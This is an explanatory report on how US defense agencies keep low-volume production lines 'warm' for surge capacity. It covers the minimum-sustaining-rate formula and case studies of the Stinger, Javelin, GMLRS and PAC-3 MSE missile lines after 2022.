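# Warm production lines and minimum sustaining rates as a way to keep surge capacity alive

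## What a minimum sustaining rate is and how it is calculated

A warm production line is a factory line that keeps running at a low rate in quiet years, so that its workers, tools and suppliers stay in use and output can rise quickly in an emergency. This quick, temporary rise is called a surge, and it stops short of converting the civilian economy to war work, which the United States did in the 1940s. Governments pay for warm lines mainly in defense, where peacetime orders for a missile or a nerve-agent antidote may be too small to keep a plant open and a war could multiply demand within weeks. Pandemic vaccines pose the same problem, and so may other things governments need rarely but urgently, such as computing power. A line that has stopped altogether is called cold and must be restarted before it can deliver, a problem the United States faced with the Stinger anti-aircraft missile after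 Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

The minimum sustaining rate is the lowest output at which a producer stays viable. It determines how much a government must buy, or how large a fee it must pay, to keep a line warm in years when it needs little of the product.

### Why idle capacity decays and why buyers cut it

Many production lines deteriorate once closed, which can cancel the savings from closing a line and reopening it in an emergency. Skilled workers find other jobs and take their unwritten knowledge with them. Owners scrap the tooling or put it to other uses. Small suppliers, some with only one customer for a part, stop making it, which the industry calls obsolescence. After a long gap, the producer may also have to requalify the product, which means proving through tests that new people, machines and parts can still make it to specification.

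New hires on classified weapons also need security clearances, as Cancian, Saxton and colleagues (2020) point out in *Industrial Mobilization*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Clearances ran late even in peacetime, and a surge would bring thousands of applicants at once. Finding new suppliers takes time too. When the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter program, replacing about 1,000 Turkish-made parts became a multi-year effort, even though the aircraft was already in production.

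Spare capacity is the obvious insurance, but it costs money every year. American officials, military officers and executives who met at West Point in 1981 concluded that industry could sustain production in a war only if it overproduced in peacetime and somebody bore the cost. Nobody volunteered to bear it, and although the Reagan administration doubled procurement spending between 1980 and 1985, it created no standby capacity.

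With the end of the Cold War, the US defense budget fell by 40 percent in constant dollars between 1989 and 1998, and procurement spending fell 60 percent from its 1985 peak. The Air Force, which had bought as many as 250 new fighters a year under Reagan, bought none in 1995. At a dinner the industry still calls the "last supper", Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told the heads of the leading contractors that the Pentagon would let some of them go out of business. The Clinton administration eased antitrust enforcement, and the companies merged in deals worth $55 billion from 1992 to 1997. The merged firms closed surplus lines, laid off workers and cut overhead. By the 2010s a single assembly line was building more than 80 percent of Army and Marine Corps vehicles.

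General Joseph Dunford, then the senior US military officer, called the result "brittle" in 2017. It is hard to call the cuts foolish at the time, because most academics and policy analysts of the 1990s regarded the surplus plants as waste and no long war was in prospect. Industry still managed some respectable surges in the 2000s. Output of the Army's medium trucks rose from 2,115 in fiscal year 2000 to 11,460 in 2007, and twelve firms took up production of mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan. But the trucks came off lines that were already running, and the mine-resistant vehicles drew heavily on products already on the market. Manufacturers have neither advantage when they restart a guided missile line that has gone cold.

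### The official production rates

The definitions that American officials use are in the Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation* (2017). Program offices must report three yearly rates on a budget form, the P-21, for every cost element worth $5 million or more:

- The *minimum sustaining rate* can be any of three things: the output that keeps the line open and its suppliers responsive, the quantity that spares the government start-up costs after a break, or whatever quantity the contractor will take on at a reasonable cost.
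- The *economical rate* is the most efficient output with one eight-hour shift, five days a week, on existing or planned equipment. Budget staff call it the 1-8-5 rate.
- The *maximum rate* is the most that the contractor can produce with tooling that it already has or that earlier budgets have planned. The office must state the number of shifts.

The three versions of the minimum can differ. A rate high enough for the main contractor may be too low to sustain a lower-tier supplier, a firm further down the supply chain that is often the only source of a part.

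"Economic rate" is also an imprecise term. *Achieve Stable and Economical Production Rates*, a set of Pentagon training slides, defines it as the highest output at the least total cost, and acknowledges that a single daytime shift may not achieve it. It advises ordering between the minimum sustaining rate and the economic rate. Below the minimum, the government pays a premium because each unit carries a larger share of the fixed costs. Above the economic rate, the contractor may have to add plant that later stands partly empty. The slides also caution that program managers will depend on industry for estimates of both production rates and minimum sustaining rates, and will have only a limited ability to check them.

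Officials also sometimes record the figures incorrectly. Cancian and colleagues found an Army trailer program whose P-21 form listed a minimum of 20, a 1-8-5 rate of 20 and a maximum of 80. That maximum is four times the 1-8-5 rate, although a day holds only three eight-hour shifts. A satellite office had entered yearly figures as monthly ones, which implied that its contractor could build 48 large satellites a year. A radar program listed four manufacturers that shared one production line. Several offices seem to have calculated the maximum by tripling the 1-8-5 rate.

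After cleaning the data as far as they could, the researchers used it to estimate how long American industry would need to replace the country's whole inventory of each major weapon. They left the minimum sustaining rate out, since they were studying increases in output. Their calculation assumes that the line runs at the 1-8-5 rate while it gears up and at the maximum afterwards:

Years to replace = lead time + (inventory − lead time × 1-8-5 rate) / maximum rate

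*Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian and Saxton 2020), an earlier version of the study, works through this calculation for the Apache attack helicopter. The inventory is 639, the 1-8-5 rate is 98 a year, the maximum rate is 144 a year and the lead time is one year. The plant builds 98 helicopters in the first year and the other 541 in 3.76 years at the maximum rate, for a total of 4.76 years. Building all 639 at the 1-8-5 rate would take 6.5 years.

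In the final study, the average time across the major programs is 13.8 years at the 1-8-5 rate and 8.4 years with a surge. Three shifts cut the time by far less than the expected two-thirds or about that, because test stands, special tools and floor space run out first. The average time with a surge has also worsened, rising from 6.6 years in 1999 to 8.7 in 2020 on the earlier version's figures.

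These averages are rough. In the earlier version, only 45 of 75 major programs other than ships had reported production rates, and the researchers set aside ten of those as implausible. The lead times are for ordinary reorders, so they probably understate how long a real surge takes to begin and make it look quicker than it would be. A war also calls for replacing losses and spent munitions, which may come to much more or much less than one inventory. These other problems could push the averages either way. The averages are better evidence that many existing plants have limited room to expand than they are for any exact number of years.

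### When the Defense Logistics Agency will consider paying

The fullest public method for calculating a minimum sustaining rate comes from the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts, medicines, clothing and other consumables for the US armed forces. Its Warstopper program, set up after Congress called in the early 1990s for preserving the industrial base, covers items whose absence would stop a fighting force. The agency's instruction *Industrial Capabilities Program (ICP)* (2011) governs its minimum sustaining rate studies, and the agency may not sign a contract to sustain a line without one. This fits a wider Pentagon rule, recorded in Manufacturing and Industrial Base Policy's *Related DoD Directives, Handbooks, Manuals, and Reference Documents*, that any spending specifically to preserve an industrial capability must be based on a thorough analysis.

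A study normally goes ahead only if the product meets a national security requirement, the capability will continue to exist, and the next generation of equipment will also need the product. The first warning may come from a supplier whose orders are falling, a contracting officer who hears that a manufacturer is about to quit, a member of Congress, or the Pentagon office that tracks parts that are becoming unavailable.

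The responsible manager then has to rule out simpler remedies by checking whether another firm can make the item, whether a multi-year contract would steady the supplier's business, and whether the government itself has blocked export sales that would keep the line busy. Late deliveries and quality faults do not qualify because they count as ordinary vendor problems. If the plant can make more than the military needs, the agency does not have to preserve the excess capacity.

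Next comes a technical review of what would actually be lost. The study team must establish:

- whether a change in the rate of activity would affect a specific skill, process or piece of equipment;
- whether the producer could rebuild a skilled workforce;
- whether the process yields good products at different rates;
- whether equipment, tooling and material will be available when the military needs them;
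- whether anyone has restarted the activity after an earlier interruption, however brief.

That last item is the most informative, because a successful restart is much better evidence than a contractor's forecast of ruin. The agency starts out skeptical. It observes that very few capabilities disappear completely when one line shuts, because the same people and machines often make other things. It acts only if the time or cost of rebuilding the capability would keep the Pentagon from meeting its mission, and it tells study teams that the purpose is not to rescue any particular company.

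### The alternatives to a warm line

Keeping the line running is the last of seven options the agency tells its analysts to compare. The first is to do nothing, which makes sense when the current need is ending and any future product will be quite different. Another is to buy abroad where domestic-sourcing laws allow it. The agency encourages the use of reliable foreign suppliers to widen competition. Analysts may also find a substitute already in use in another program or in industry, or a new technology that replaces either the product or the troublesome manufacturing process.

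A life-of-type buy is a single purchase of all the units the military expects to need for as long as it uses the product. It removes the need for a production line if the forecast is right and the goods survive storage. For goods that expire, the agency stockpiles and replenishes them, as it did with the automatic injectors that soldiers carry against nerve agents.

Under a smart shutdown, production stops but the owner preserves what a restart would need. Staff store and maintain the tooling, keep track of who has which skills, film the processes, build computer models of the product and stock critical raw materials. This costs less than running the plant, but it does little for the suppliers, who still lose their orders, and videos are a poor replacement for experienced technicians.

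If the government decides to keep production going, it has three ways to pay. A bridge contract holds output at a set rate across a gap between two periods of real demand. A minimum sustaining rate contract spreads orders out so the line never falls below the rate that keeps it warm. Or the government can pay only the fixed costs that sales don't cover, without buying extra goods.

Nerve-agent injectors are an example of the last of these. A federal notice reposted by SAM Daily (2011) describes a contract with the manufacturer, Meridian Medical Technologies, that had a separate line for "base maintenance", which covered services, including salaries, to maintain a "warm industrial base". The injectors were cheap, at $8.49 for the main antidote device. With a separate payment for readiness, the unit price does not have to include the cost of standing by. The arrangement did not guarantee permanent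 supply, though. Welski (2026), in *Troop Support procures nerve agent antidote, enhances warfighter readiness*, reports that in December 2025 the agency had to negotiate with industry to reopen a line of supply for the antidote injectors. The new three-year contract makes between about 250,000 and 1 million available.

### The formula and an invented example

To choose among these payments, the analyst needs the break-even point. The contractor supplies three figures for the item under study: fixed costs, such as rent, insurance and salaries, which stay the same whatever the output; the variable cost of each unit, such as materials and direct labor; and the selling price. Then:

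Minimum sustaining rate = annual fixed costs / (price − variable cost per unit)

The bottom line of the fraction is the contribution margin, the amount that each sale leaves over to pay the fixed costs.

A hypothetical plant has fixed costs of $12 million a year and sells each unit for $100,000, with a variable cost of $60,000. Each sale contributes $40,000 toward fixed costs, so the plant must sell 300 units a year to break even. If the military needs only 180, the government could buy the other 120 for $12 million and store them. Alternatively, since 180 sales contribute $7.2 million, it could pay the remaining $4.8 million of fixed costs, which would keep the supplier solvent without adding stock.

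The two bills differ by $7.2 million, the variable cost of the 120 units. Once the government has accepted that it must pay the plant's fixed costs, each extra unit costs it $60,000, not $100,000. Buying the units makes sense if the military would value them at that price, but not if they will expire on the shelf or the warehouses are full. In those two cases, the agency suggests covering only the fixed costs.

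The agency also tells analysts to ask whether the plant is bigger than it needs to be. A company may still be paying for machines that it bought for a level of demand that will not return. If the invented plant retires its idle machines and brings fixed costs down to $9 million, the minimum falls to 225 units. The agency's name for the revised figure is the adjusted cost basis, and the saving is large:

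| Arrangement, with demand at 180 units | Minimum rate | Extra cost to the government | Units left in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy up to the minimum | 300 | $12.0m | 120 |
| Pay only the uncovered fixed costs | 300 | $4.8m | 0 |
| Retire idle machines, then buy up to the minimum | 225 | $4.5m | 45 |
| Retire idle machines, then pay only the uncovered fixed costs | 225 | $1.8m | 0 |

The calculated minimum is sensitive to the costs the contractor reports. If the company puts its variable cost at $70,000 a unit instead of $60,000, the minimum rises from 300 units to 400. A higher price lowers the minimum, which can be misleading. At $120,000 a unit, the same plant breaks even at 200 units, but the government pays $3.6 million more for its 180 units and still has to cover $1.2 million of fixed costs, for a total of $4.8 million, the same as at the original price. The agency knows that contractors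 may ask for a higher price to operate at the minimum rate, and it wants the final analysis to show any increase separately.

Analysts must also question figures that look unreasonable and take the finished calculation back to the contractor so that it can correct mistakes. They must consider the risk of going ahead without a formal audit, and they may need to adjust costs that are more than 18 months old. These safeguards don't remove the dependence on the contractor, which may regard its costs as a trade secret and has an obvious interest in the result.

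A plant could break even at a rate so low that its workers fall out of practice or a delicate process stops giving consistent results. Where that is a danger, the agency requires a separate technical analysis of the lowest rate that would preserve the capability. If that rate is higher than the break-even rate, it becomes the minimum sustaining rate.

### The return-on-investment test and the fenced stock

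After calculating the rate, the analyst divides the total benefits of the proposed contract by its total cost. A ratio of at least one supports going ahead. The benefits may include costs the government avoids, such as price increases, rush-delivery charges, and the cost of rebuilding the industry if it let the line close.

This test is easier to pass than it sounds because the agency counts the goods it buys as a benefit equal to their cost, so a purchase starts at a ratio of one before the analyst adds anything else. In the invented example, spending $12 million on 120 units passes at once. The $4.8 million payment buys no goods, so it passes only if the analyst can find $4.8 million of avoided costs elsewhere. The calculation therefore favors the more expensive option. It also relies on the stock being worth what it cost, which is doubtful for units the military would not otherwise have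 bought. A positive result would not settle whether standby capacity is worth its cost to society as a whole, which depends on how likely the emergency is and how much harm a shortage would do.

The main restraint on the purchases is a limit on stock. The surplus from a contract, plus all other war reserves of the item, may not exceed the armed services' formally stated wartime need unless the agency's senior procurement executive grants an exception. Where several firms make the item, the contracting officer should check which already run at or above their minimum sustaining rate and direct orders to the others.

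The agency then keeps the surplus apart from its everyday inventory. Staff manually move it into a separate account, under a code that blocks routine release, and flag the item record. They may issue it when a military operation or disaster pushes demand above peacetime levels and ordinary stocks cannot meet it. In peacetime they may issue it only in narrow circumstances, such as when a missing part has grounded a weapon system or to prevent loss of life. Before releasing anything, staff must consider how to replace it, and with approval they can spend the proceeds on new stock. Without such rules, ordinary shortages would use up the reserve, and it might be gone when a war began even if the records still showed it.

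### Whether the instruction is still in force

The 2011 instruction was still on the agency's website in September 2025, and no notice of cancellation has surfaced, but this does not prove that it still governs practice. The agency has renumbered at least one companion document, the main Warstopper instruction, which the 2011 text cites as number 1212 and the Defense Logistics Agency's *17.9301 Definitions* (2024) cite as 5025.03. However, the agency's *11.603 Procedures* still refer buyers to Instruction 1211, from the same old series. The 2011 instruction also has no expiry date, whereas an instruction that the Defense Logistics Agency (2015) issued on a different subject was set to expire after ten years.

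The Warstopper program is still active. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Agency podcast highlights Warstopper program's readiness mission* (2025) features its current manager, and *Warstopper program changes could improve surge capabilities for critical supplies* (Reece, 2025) describes a proposal to extend it to the whole Defense Department. But its spending rules may have changed. The agency's *Warstopper Overview Briefing* says officials cannot use program money to buy finished items for stock or to level out production runs, and a minimum sustaining rate contract does something very similar to both. That restriction is difficult to reconcile with the same briefing's list of common strategies, which includes maintenance contracts that preserve capacity "through the purchase of end items". The break-even arithmetic is sound regardless of the instruction's status, but the agency may no longer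 buy surplus stock in the way the 2011 text sets out.

### What the formula does not measure

All three inputs to the formula come from the producer's accounts. They show whether the firm can pay its bills, but not how fast it could raise output. Two plants that each break even at 300 units a year have the same minimum sustaining rate, even if their surge capacity is very different. One might have idle machines and two empty shifts, and could reach 900 units a year within months. The other might send every unit through a single test chamber that already runs around the clock, and could reach perhaps 330.

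The adjusted cost basis can make a surge even harder. Retiring idle machines saved the invented plant's customer several million dollars a year, but a surge may need those same machines. An analyst who follows the formula will tend to produce a smaller, cheaper plant that is harder to expand, which is roughly what the mergers of the 1990s did to the whole industry. Whoever pays to keep a line warm has to decide separately how much unused equipment to keep with it, and accept that keeping it raises the minimum rate.

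The Defense Logistics Agency handles surge under different rules. Its *Surge and Sustainment (S&S)* (2020) requires bidders on critical items to submit a plan for meeting wartime quantities that identifies any shortfall and any other customers with a claim on the same resources. Food suppliers must also explain how they would halve their normal lead times. During the contract, the company has ten working days to report anything that damages its surge capability, and the government may test that capability at any time at no extra charge. A test can cover subcontractors' equipment, staff and raw materials, which a break-even analysis of the main contractor would leave out.

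Wartime requirements can far exceed peacetime orders, and the gap varies by product. A companion notice in SAM Daily (2011) lists estimated yearly orders of 2.4 million injectors for the nerve-agent contract and a surge requirement of about 3.4 million. The surge requirement is only slightly larger than a normal year's orders for the main antidote device, but about four and a half times as large for pralidoxime, another of the drugs.

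Even these numbers are forecasts, and wars can make them wrong. Coppedge, an official who has worked on Warstopper since it began, told the Defense Logistics Agency's news service that planners work from past demand or best guesses, and that industry then struggles to increase production when a contingency changes what the military needs. Coppedge gave the example of windshields for the Army's Black Hawk and Apache helicopters. Only one company made them, and they failed more often in the harsh conditions of Operation Desert Storm than they ever had in peacetime.

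## Four missile lines before and after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine

The war in Ukraine tested warm and cold production lines on a larger scale than any exercise had. From 2022 the United States sent Ukraine weapons from its own stocks under Presidential Drawdown Authority, then ordered replacements from the makers. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Controls Over Funds Provided for the Replenishment of Defense Articles* (2025) reports 74 of these transfers, worth $31.8 billion, and $39.3 billion from Congress for replacements. Several missile factories therefore got much the same request from the same customer at about the same time. By 2024, two had raised output by 40 percent or more and another by 14 percent, while the Stinger line was still about two years from delivering its first replacement.

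In 1982, forty years before the invasion, the Pentagon tested its mobilization plans in an exercise called Proud Saber 83, which Loidolt (2025) describes in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*. Officials concluded that a six-month surge would bring "only a negligible increase in production". Some components took too long to arrive, specialized equipment was short, and the parts that limited output came from single subcontractors. The mergers of the 1990s did not fix this. When the Pentagon examined 35 important munitions in the 2010s, it found that 98 percent of the critical components from second- and third-tier suppliers had only one source.

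### The four missiles and how Loidolt chose them

Loidolt, a research fellow at the National Defense University in Washington, wanted to know why some missile lines sped up after the invasion and others did not. The starting point was a Pentagon press release of September 2024, which advertised large increases in output alongside $5.3 billion of new investment and left readers to connect the two. A release like that naturally omits the failures, so Loidolt also included a missile whose output had stagnated. The four are:

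- *Stinger*, a shoulder-fired missile that homes in on low-flying planes, helicopters and drones. Raytheon builds it.
- *Javelin*, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile with a range of up to four kilometers in most conditions. Raytheon and Lockheed Martin build it through a joint venture.
- *GMLRS*, the Guided Multiple Launch Rocket System, a Lockheed Martin rocket that hits targets on the ground about 70 kilometers away. Ukraine used it against Russian depots and missile launch sites behind the front.
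- *PAC-3 MSE*, the newest interceptor for the Patriot air defense system, also from Lockheed Martin. It shoots down aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles.

All four are guided weapons that Ukraine received before 2024, and officials or the manufacturer had said they wanted to speed up production of each one. The Army manages all four, which rules out differences between the armed services as an explanation.

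| Missile | First fielded or fired | Orders before the invasion | Output, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger | 1981 | No US purchase for 18 years; occasional foreign orders | No replacements expected before 2026 |
| Javelin | 1996 | US and foreign orders that together reached the minimum rate | Up 14% |
| GMLRS | 2005 | Over 26,000 rockets, US and foreign, 2017 to 2021 | Up about 40% |
| PAC-3 MSE | 2015 | Over 1,000 for the US Army, 2015 to 2021 | Up over 100% |

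Loidolt concludes that purchases and investments made before the war produced this pattern, not the money and emergency powers of 2022. Loidolt acknowledges that the four cases are not a random sample and are not perfectly comparable. Four cases are also too few for statistical analysis, so the argument depends on what happened inside each program.

The measurements are also less precise than they appear. The percentages match the increases that the Pentagon chose to publicize. Loidolt compares them with the 1-8-5 and maximum rates from the Army's budget forms, which describe what a plant could make, not what it delivered. Cancian and colleagues found impossible numbers for satellites and trailers in those forms. For Javelin, output rose while the maximum rate on the form fell.

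### Stinger: restarting a line that had gone cold

When Russia invaded, American forces had not bought a new Stinger for 18 years. The Army was extending the life of its existing missiles by fitting upgrade kits at its ammunition plant in Oklahoma, according to HigherGov's *Stinger Mods*, a commercial summary of the budget documents. That work kept the plant busy and gave some business to the rocket motor maker, Aerojet Rocketdyne, which had supplied motors for the upgrades and for foreign sales for decades, as L3Harris' *Aerojet Rocketdyne's Stinger Propulsion Contract* (2024) describes. But it gave little work to the people who built seekers, the part that finds the target.

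Raytheon started and stopped the line at the Tucson, Arizona, factory seven times to fill foreign orders. This gave assemblers some practice but did not keep the supply chain alive. The foreign customers supplied many of the rare and dated parts themselves, so the firms that might have gone on making those parts got few orders.

In November 2020, the Army told industry that its Stinger inventory was in decline and that one version of the missile would be obsolete in fiscal year 2023, according to a notice quoted in Overt Defense's *US Army Issues RFI Seeking Stinger Replacement* (2020). Loidolt describes American stocks as full, which is hard to reconcile with the notice. The Pentagon has said that the line closed in December 2020, according to a Reuters story in The Business Standard, *US Army signs $687 million deal to restock Stingers after Ukraine shipments*. In July 2021, Raytheon won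 another contract, mainly for foreign governments, worth $320.7 million according to MilitaryLeak's *Raytheon Awarded $320 Million US Army Contract for Stinger Surface-to-air Missile Production* (2021).

By late April 2022 the United States had given Ukraine nearly a quarter of its Stingers, The Washington Times (2022) reported. Purchases followed quickly. In a notice dated May 1, the Pentagon moved about $674 million to Stinger purchases and $809 million to Javelins, according to Breaking Defense (2022). On May 25 the Army ordered Stingers under an undefinitized contract with a limit of $624.6 million. This type of contract lets a company start work before the two sides agree on a final price.

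Raytheon then had to rebuild its ability to make the missile. Several seeker components were no longer on the market, so engineers had to redesign them before full production could resume. In June 2023, Raytheon's president, Wes Kremer, told the news site Defense One, in *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production*, that the company was bringing back retired employees in their seventies to teach new ones how to build the missile. He said staff were also taking test equipment out of warehouses and "blowing the spider webs off". Workers assemble the Stinger by hand, including the nose cone. Automating the work would have required redesigning the entire seeker and a long certification process, so Raytheon decided to build the missile as it had four decades earlier. Kremer expected it to take about 30 months for missiles to come off the line, mostly because of the time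 needed to set up the factory and train people.

The line was still producing some missiles during this period. Selinger reports in *Stinger missile production to rise 50% by 2025, US Army says* that the Army planned to raise output by half, to 60 a month, which implies that Raytheon was already building about 40. The likeliest way to reconcile this with Kremer's account is that the company was filling foreign orders from an old stock of parts while it prepared for the larger American order. The Army told Selinger that production would use the old infrared and ultraviolet detectors until they ran out, and that finished missiles would include redesigned ones from 2026. A factory can apparently keep assembling missiles after some of their parts have gone out of production.

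#### How many Stingers the Army ordered, and how many have arrived

Reports differ on the size of the May 2022 Stinger order. Reuters saw a document that listed 1,468 missiles for $687 million, and Defense One later reported 1,700. The Army's announcement, *Army Awards Contracts to Accelerate Javelin and Stinger Production* (Ames, 2022), gives no quantity. It does show that the order also covered gripstocks (the reusable handle and trigger), battery coolant units and test equipment, which explains part of the confusion over money. The best primary source for the quantity is Raytheon (2022), which announced a contract for 1,300 missiles at $624 million. This report uses that figure because Selinger gives the same quantity and the contract value matches the Army's. A further order of $34.6 million followed in August, according to Shephard Media's *Raytheon to supply US Army with more Stingers*,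 and may account for some of the higher counts.

No public tally shows how many of the 1,300 missiles had reached the Army by late 2026. Early estimates were that production would resume in 2023. By late 2022 the Pentagon and Raytheon both expected the first deliveries no sooner than mid-2026, and Defense Daily reported that the contract was due to be completed by the end of June 2026. At 60 a month, 1,300 missiles take almost 22 months. A line that reached its full rate in January 2025 and built only for the Army would therefore finish in October 2026, after the contract's completion date, and Raytheon also had missiles to build for foreign customers.

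The Army's actions since then suggest that the program is still being repaired. Its fiscal year 2026 budget request included $505.9 million for Stinger and was still funding redesigns of the detector, a second sensor and some custom chips, according to HigherGov's summary. The Army also signed a new production contract, worth $578 million through 2031 according to Polygon Journal's *U.S. Army Places new Order for Stinger Missiles*. More foreign buyers are waiting, including Taiwan, which has signaled plans for roughly 2,000 missiles, according to Army Recognition's *New US $580M Stinger order signals long-term commitment to allied air defense*.

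Letting the line close would have made more sense if a successor had been ready, since Defense Logistics Agency guidance allows for doing nothing when a different product is about to take over. But in August 2026, nearly six years after the line closed, the Army had no replacement in production. *Army Widens Stinger Surface-To-Air Missile Replacement Search* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Army was still widening its search for designs that month, with tests to follow in 2027. *The US Army wants thousands of air defense missiles* (Defense News, 2026) describes a plan for 11,000 replacement missiles over ten years, with only 200 in fiscal year 2028 and 500 the year after.

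### Javelin: a line running at its minimum

The Javelin line never closed. The Army said in its 2022 budget papers that the program needed the combined orders of the Army, the other services and foreign governments to reach its minimum sustaining rate.

The pooling continued after the invasion. In May 2022 the Army exercised two options for a total of 2,100 Javelins. Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Army Awards Contracts for Javelin Anti-Tank Weapon Systems* (2022) records that more than 1,300 of them drew on the emergency money for Ukraine, and that the contracts also covered Norway, Albania, Latvia and Thailand. Another 1,800 followed in September. A 2023 contract worth up to $7.2 billion included 6,300 missiles in its base period and could cover as many as 28,000, according to Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin, Raytheon's New Javelin Deal Could Cover Up To 28,000 Missiles*.

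Javelin's makers said early in 2022 that they would double production and that it might take "a couple years". Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Army Awards Javelin Production Contract* (2023) announced a target of 3,960 missiles a year by late 2026. If that is double, the starting rate was about 2,000 a year. A 14 percent rise by 2024 would then have added fewer than 300 missiles a year, while the United States was on its way to giving Ukraine more than 10,000 in total.

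Loidolt attributes the slow rise in Javelin production to rocket motors, labor and test equipment. Javelin's propulsion supplier had supply problems of its own and struggled to meet the faster schedule. The joint venture was short of workers. It also needed more tooling and test equipment, which takes a long time to build, and the new sets came into use only in 2025, according to Lockheed Martin (2025). In 2026, Lockheed Martin's *Scaling Up Javelin Supply Chain* still described the higher rate as arriving "later this year", more than four years after the invasion.

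The break-even formula could not have predicted this, because a main contractor can break even on orders that leave its suppliers with no room to grow. The most a missile program can deliver is set by its tightest stage:

Output = the smallest of (assembly capacity, motors available, seekers available, test capacity)

Suppose a factory can assemble 4,000 missiles a year and test 3,000, but its supplier can provide motors for only 2,300. The factory will deliver 2,300, and neither a second shift at final assembly nor a fee for more floor space there will raise that number. A government that keeps only the last stage warm is mostly paying for capacity that will sit idle in a war for lack of parts.

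Javelin's suppliers, unlike Stinger's, had stayed in production because every new missile needed a motor, but they were running at a peacetime pace. Keeping the line at its minimum rate preserved the skill of making Javelins, so the joint venture did not have to bring back retirees or revive idle equipment. It did not give the joint venture or its suppliers the extra machines and people they needed to double production.

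### Rocket motors as a shared bottleneck

A solid rocket motor is a casing packed with fuel that burns once and cannot be stopped after it is lit. The motors have few civilian customers, so their makers' sales rise and fall with the defense budget, while makers of electronic parts can often spread their costs over sales to phone and car companies. The industry has shrunk to very few firms, and by one estimate about 1,000 lower-tier suppliers provide its raw materials and components.

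A shortage of rocket motors constrained production of all four missiles Loidolt examines. It slowed Stinger and Javelin production, and the makers of GMLRS and PAC-3 MSE had to work around it. This shared constraint cannot by itself explain why PAC-3 output doubled while Javelin output hardly rose.

Sharing suppliers creates a problem that no single program office will see in its own figures. If one company makes motors for several missiles, Javelin can get only what the company can make minus what it has promised to other programs. Each program could honestly report that its supplier has room for a 50 percent increase, but they could all be counting the same spare capacity, which they would all try to use in a war.

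*Ukraine*, a 2024 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, lists $211 million of the emergency funds for rocket motor suppliers that serve several weapons, the second-largest amount on its list after artillery ammunition. The review also describes a missile program whose supplier halted deliveries for several months. Officials then found a second supplier and paid to raise its output.

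### GMLRS: buying enough to find the problems early

GMLRS had been through booms and busts too, but the Army and foreign partners bought more than 26,000 of the rockets between 2017 and 2021. Loidolt argues that building them in quantity showed managers where production would break down next, early enough to act.

They fixed several problems before the war. They developed a new modular pod. They also bought a lifetime supply of the custom chips in the guidance set, the life-of-type buy described earlier, applied to a part instead of a whole product. By 2021 Lockheed Martin had established a second supplier of rocket motors and begun building up its capacity. The Army had also listed components heading for obsolescence, including parts of the fuze, the proximity sensor and the guidance set.

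After the invasion, the Army ordered replacement rockets in October and November 2022, and production rose about 40 percent by 2024. Despite the early repairs, motors ran short, and in 2023 Lockheed Martin was looking for yet another supplier. At the end of that year, the program still had to restart production of the rocket containers and update the guidance set. Test equipment, labor and shared suppliers remained obstacles to the Army's next goal of doubling output.

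Loidolt's article puts GMLRS production at 14,000 a month by 2024, which is almost certainly a slip for 14,000 a year. The monthly rate would mean 168,000 rockets a year, when the Army and its partners together had bought about 5,200 a year before the war. The Army requested 4,824 rockets in its fiscal year 2027 budget, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army plans 1,134 PrSM missiles and more HIMARS in FY2027*, and a plant making 14,000 a month would finish that order in about ten days. An annual figure of 14,000 implies a starting point of 10,000 a year, which is believable, though nearly twice the average number bought before the war. Some of that 10,000 may have been unused capacity.

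### PAC-3 MSE: an expansion that was already under way

PAC-3 MSE is the most impressive of the four lines but the least useful example of a surge. Its output more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, even though the interceptor is the most advanced weapon in the group and full of electronics. This shows that complexity alone doesn't prevent a missile line from surging.

The program office had managed obsolescence more actively than most. Its "product road map" set the timing of redesigns, and the office considered how soon a part was likely to become unavailable before choosing it. Lockheed Martin began expanding its factory in 2019 and finished in late 2022, months after the invasion. The company had planned before the invasion to raise production to 500 interceptors a year.

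It passed that mark and reached 550 sooner than it had projected. So about nine-tenths of the eventual rate was in the plan before anybody knew there would be a war. The wartime effort was real. Boeing had to expand production of seekers quickly, and the program had to solve its own problems with motors. But the largest increase among the four was mostly a peacetime expansion that happened to finish at the right moment. (The Army has since sought much more, with a $4.7 billion contract action in April 2026, as Ames (2026), in *U.S. Army advances accelerated PAC-3 MSE production through contract action*, reports.)

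The Army had bought a little over 1,000 missiles in the seven years to 2021, or roughly 150 a year. Orders at that rate would have filled less than a third of the enlarged plant's planned output of 500 a year, so Lockheed Martin must have been counting on foreign customers, larger American orders or both.

### Whether earlier purchases caused the later rise

Production times support Loidolt's thesis. The Department of Defense's *Contracting Fact Sheet* says advanced munitions take two to three years to produce, so a missile ordered in the summer of 2022 would be finished in the summer of 2024 at the earliest, even on a busy line. Much of what factories produced between 2022 and 2024 therefore had to depend on parts, machines and decisions from before the invasion.

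Of the $3.5 billion Congress provided in March 2022, the Pentagon reported committing 96 percent by December 2024 but paying out only about half. The DoD Inspector General found that the department had overstated both its commitments and its payments, so the true shares may be lower. Contracting officers had finished their work within weeks or months, but industry was still filling the orders nearly three years later.

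The four missiles' production increases track earlier expansion plans more closely than the quantities bought before the crisis. PAC-3 had a new factory building on the way and GMLRS had a second motor supplier, while Javelin and Stinger had nothing comparable. Quantity is a poorer guide to the ranking. If Javelin's starting rate was about 2,000 a year, its makers produced more missiles in a typical year than the Army had bought PAC-3 interceptors in seven. GMLRS also had far larger orders than PAC-3 MSE but a smaller percentage rise.

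Age tracks the size of the rise even more closely. The newest missile had the largest rise, and the others follow in exact order of age down to the Stinger, which entered service in 1981. Age could plausibly limit the rise because old designs contain parts that nobody sells and depend on skills that are lost when workers retire, and because old programs find it harder to attract long commitments. GAO found that the Pentagon was planning multi-year contracts for GMLRS and PAC-3 MSE but not for Stinger or Javelin. Officials' reasons for leaving some programs out included uncertain demand and the short remaining life of older weapons.

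Four cases are too few to separate the effects of age and earlier buying cleanly, and each can cause the other. A service stops buying a missile because it is old, and the missile becomes harder to build because the service has stopped buying it. Two facts suggest that age is not the whole explanation. GMLRS also had obsolete chips, and managers dealt with them because the line was busy enough for the problem to matter. Production of the 155mm artillery shell also rose greatly in the same years, even though its design goes back to the Second World War. The shell is an imperfect comparison, however, because it has no guidance system.

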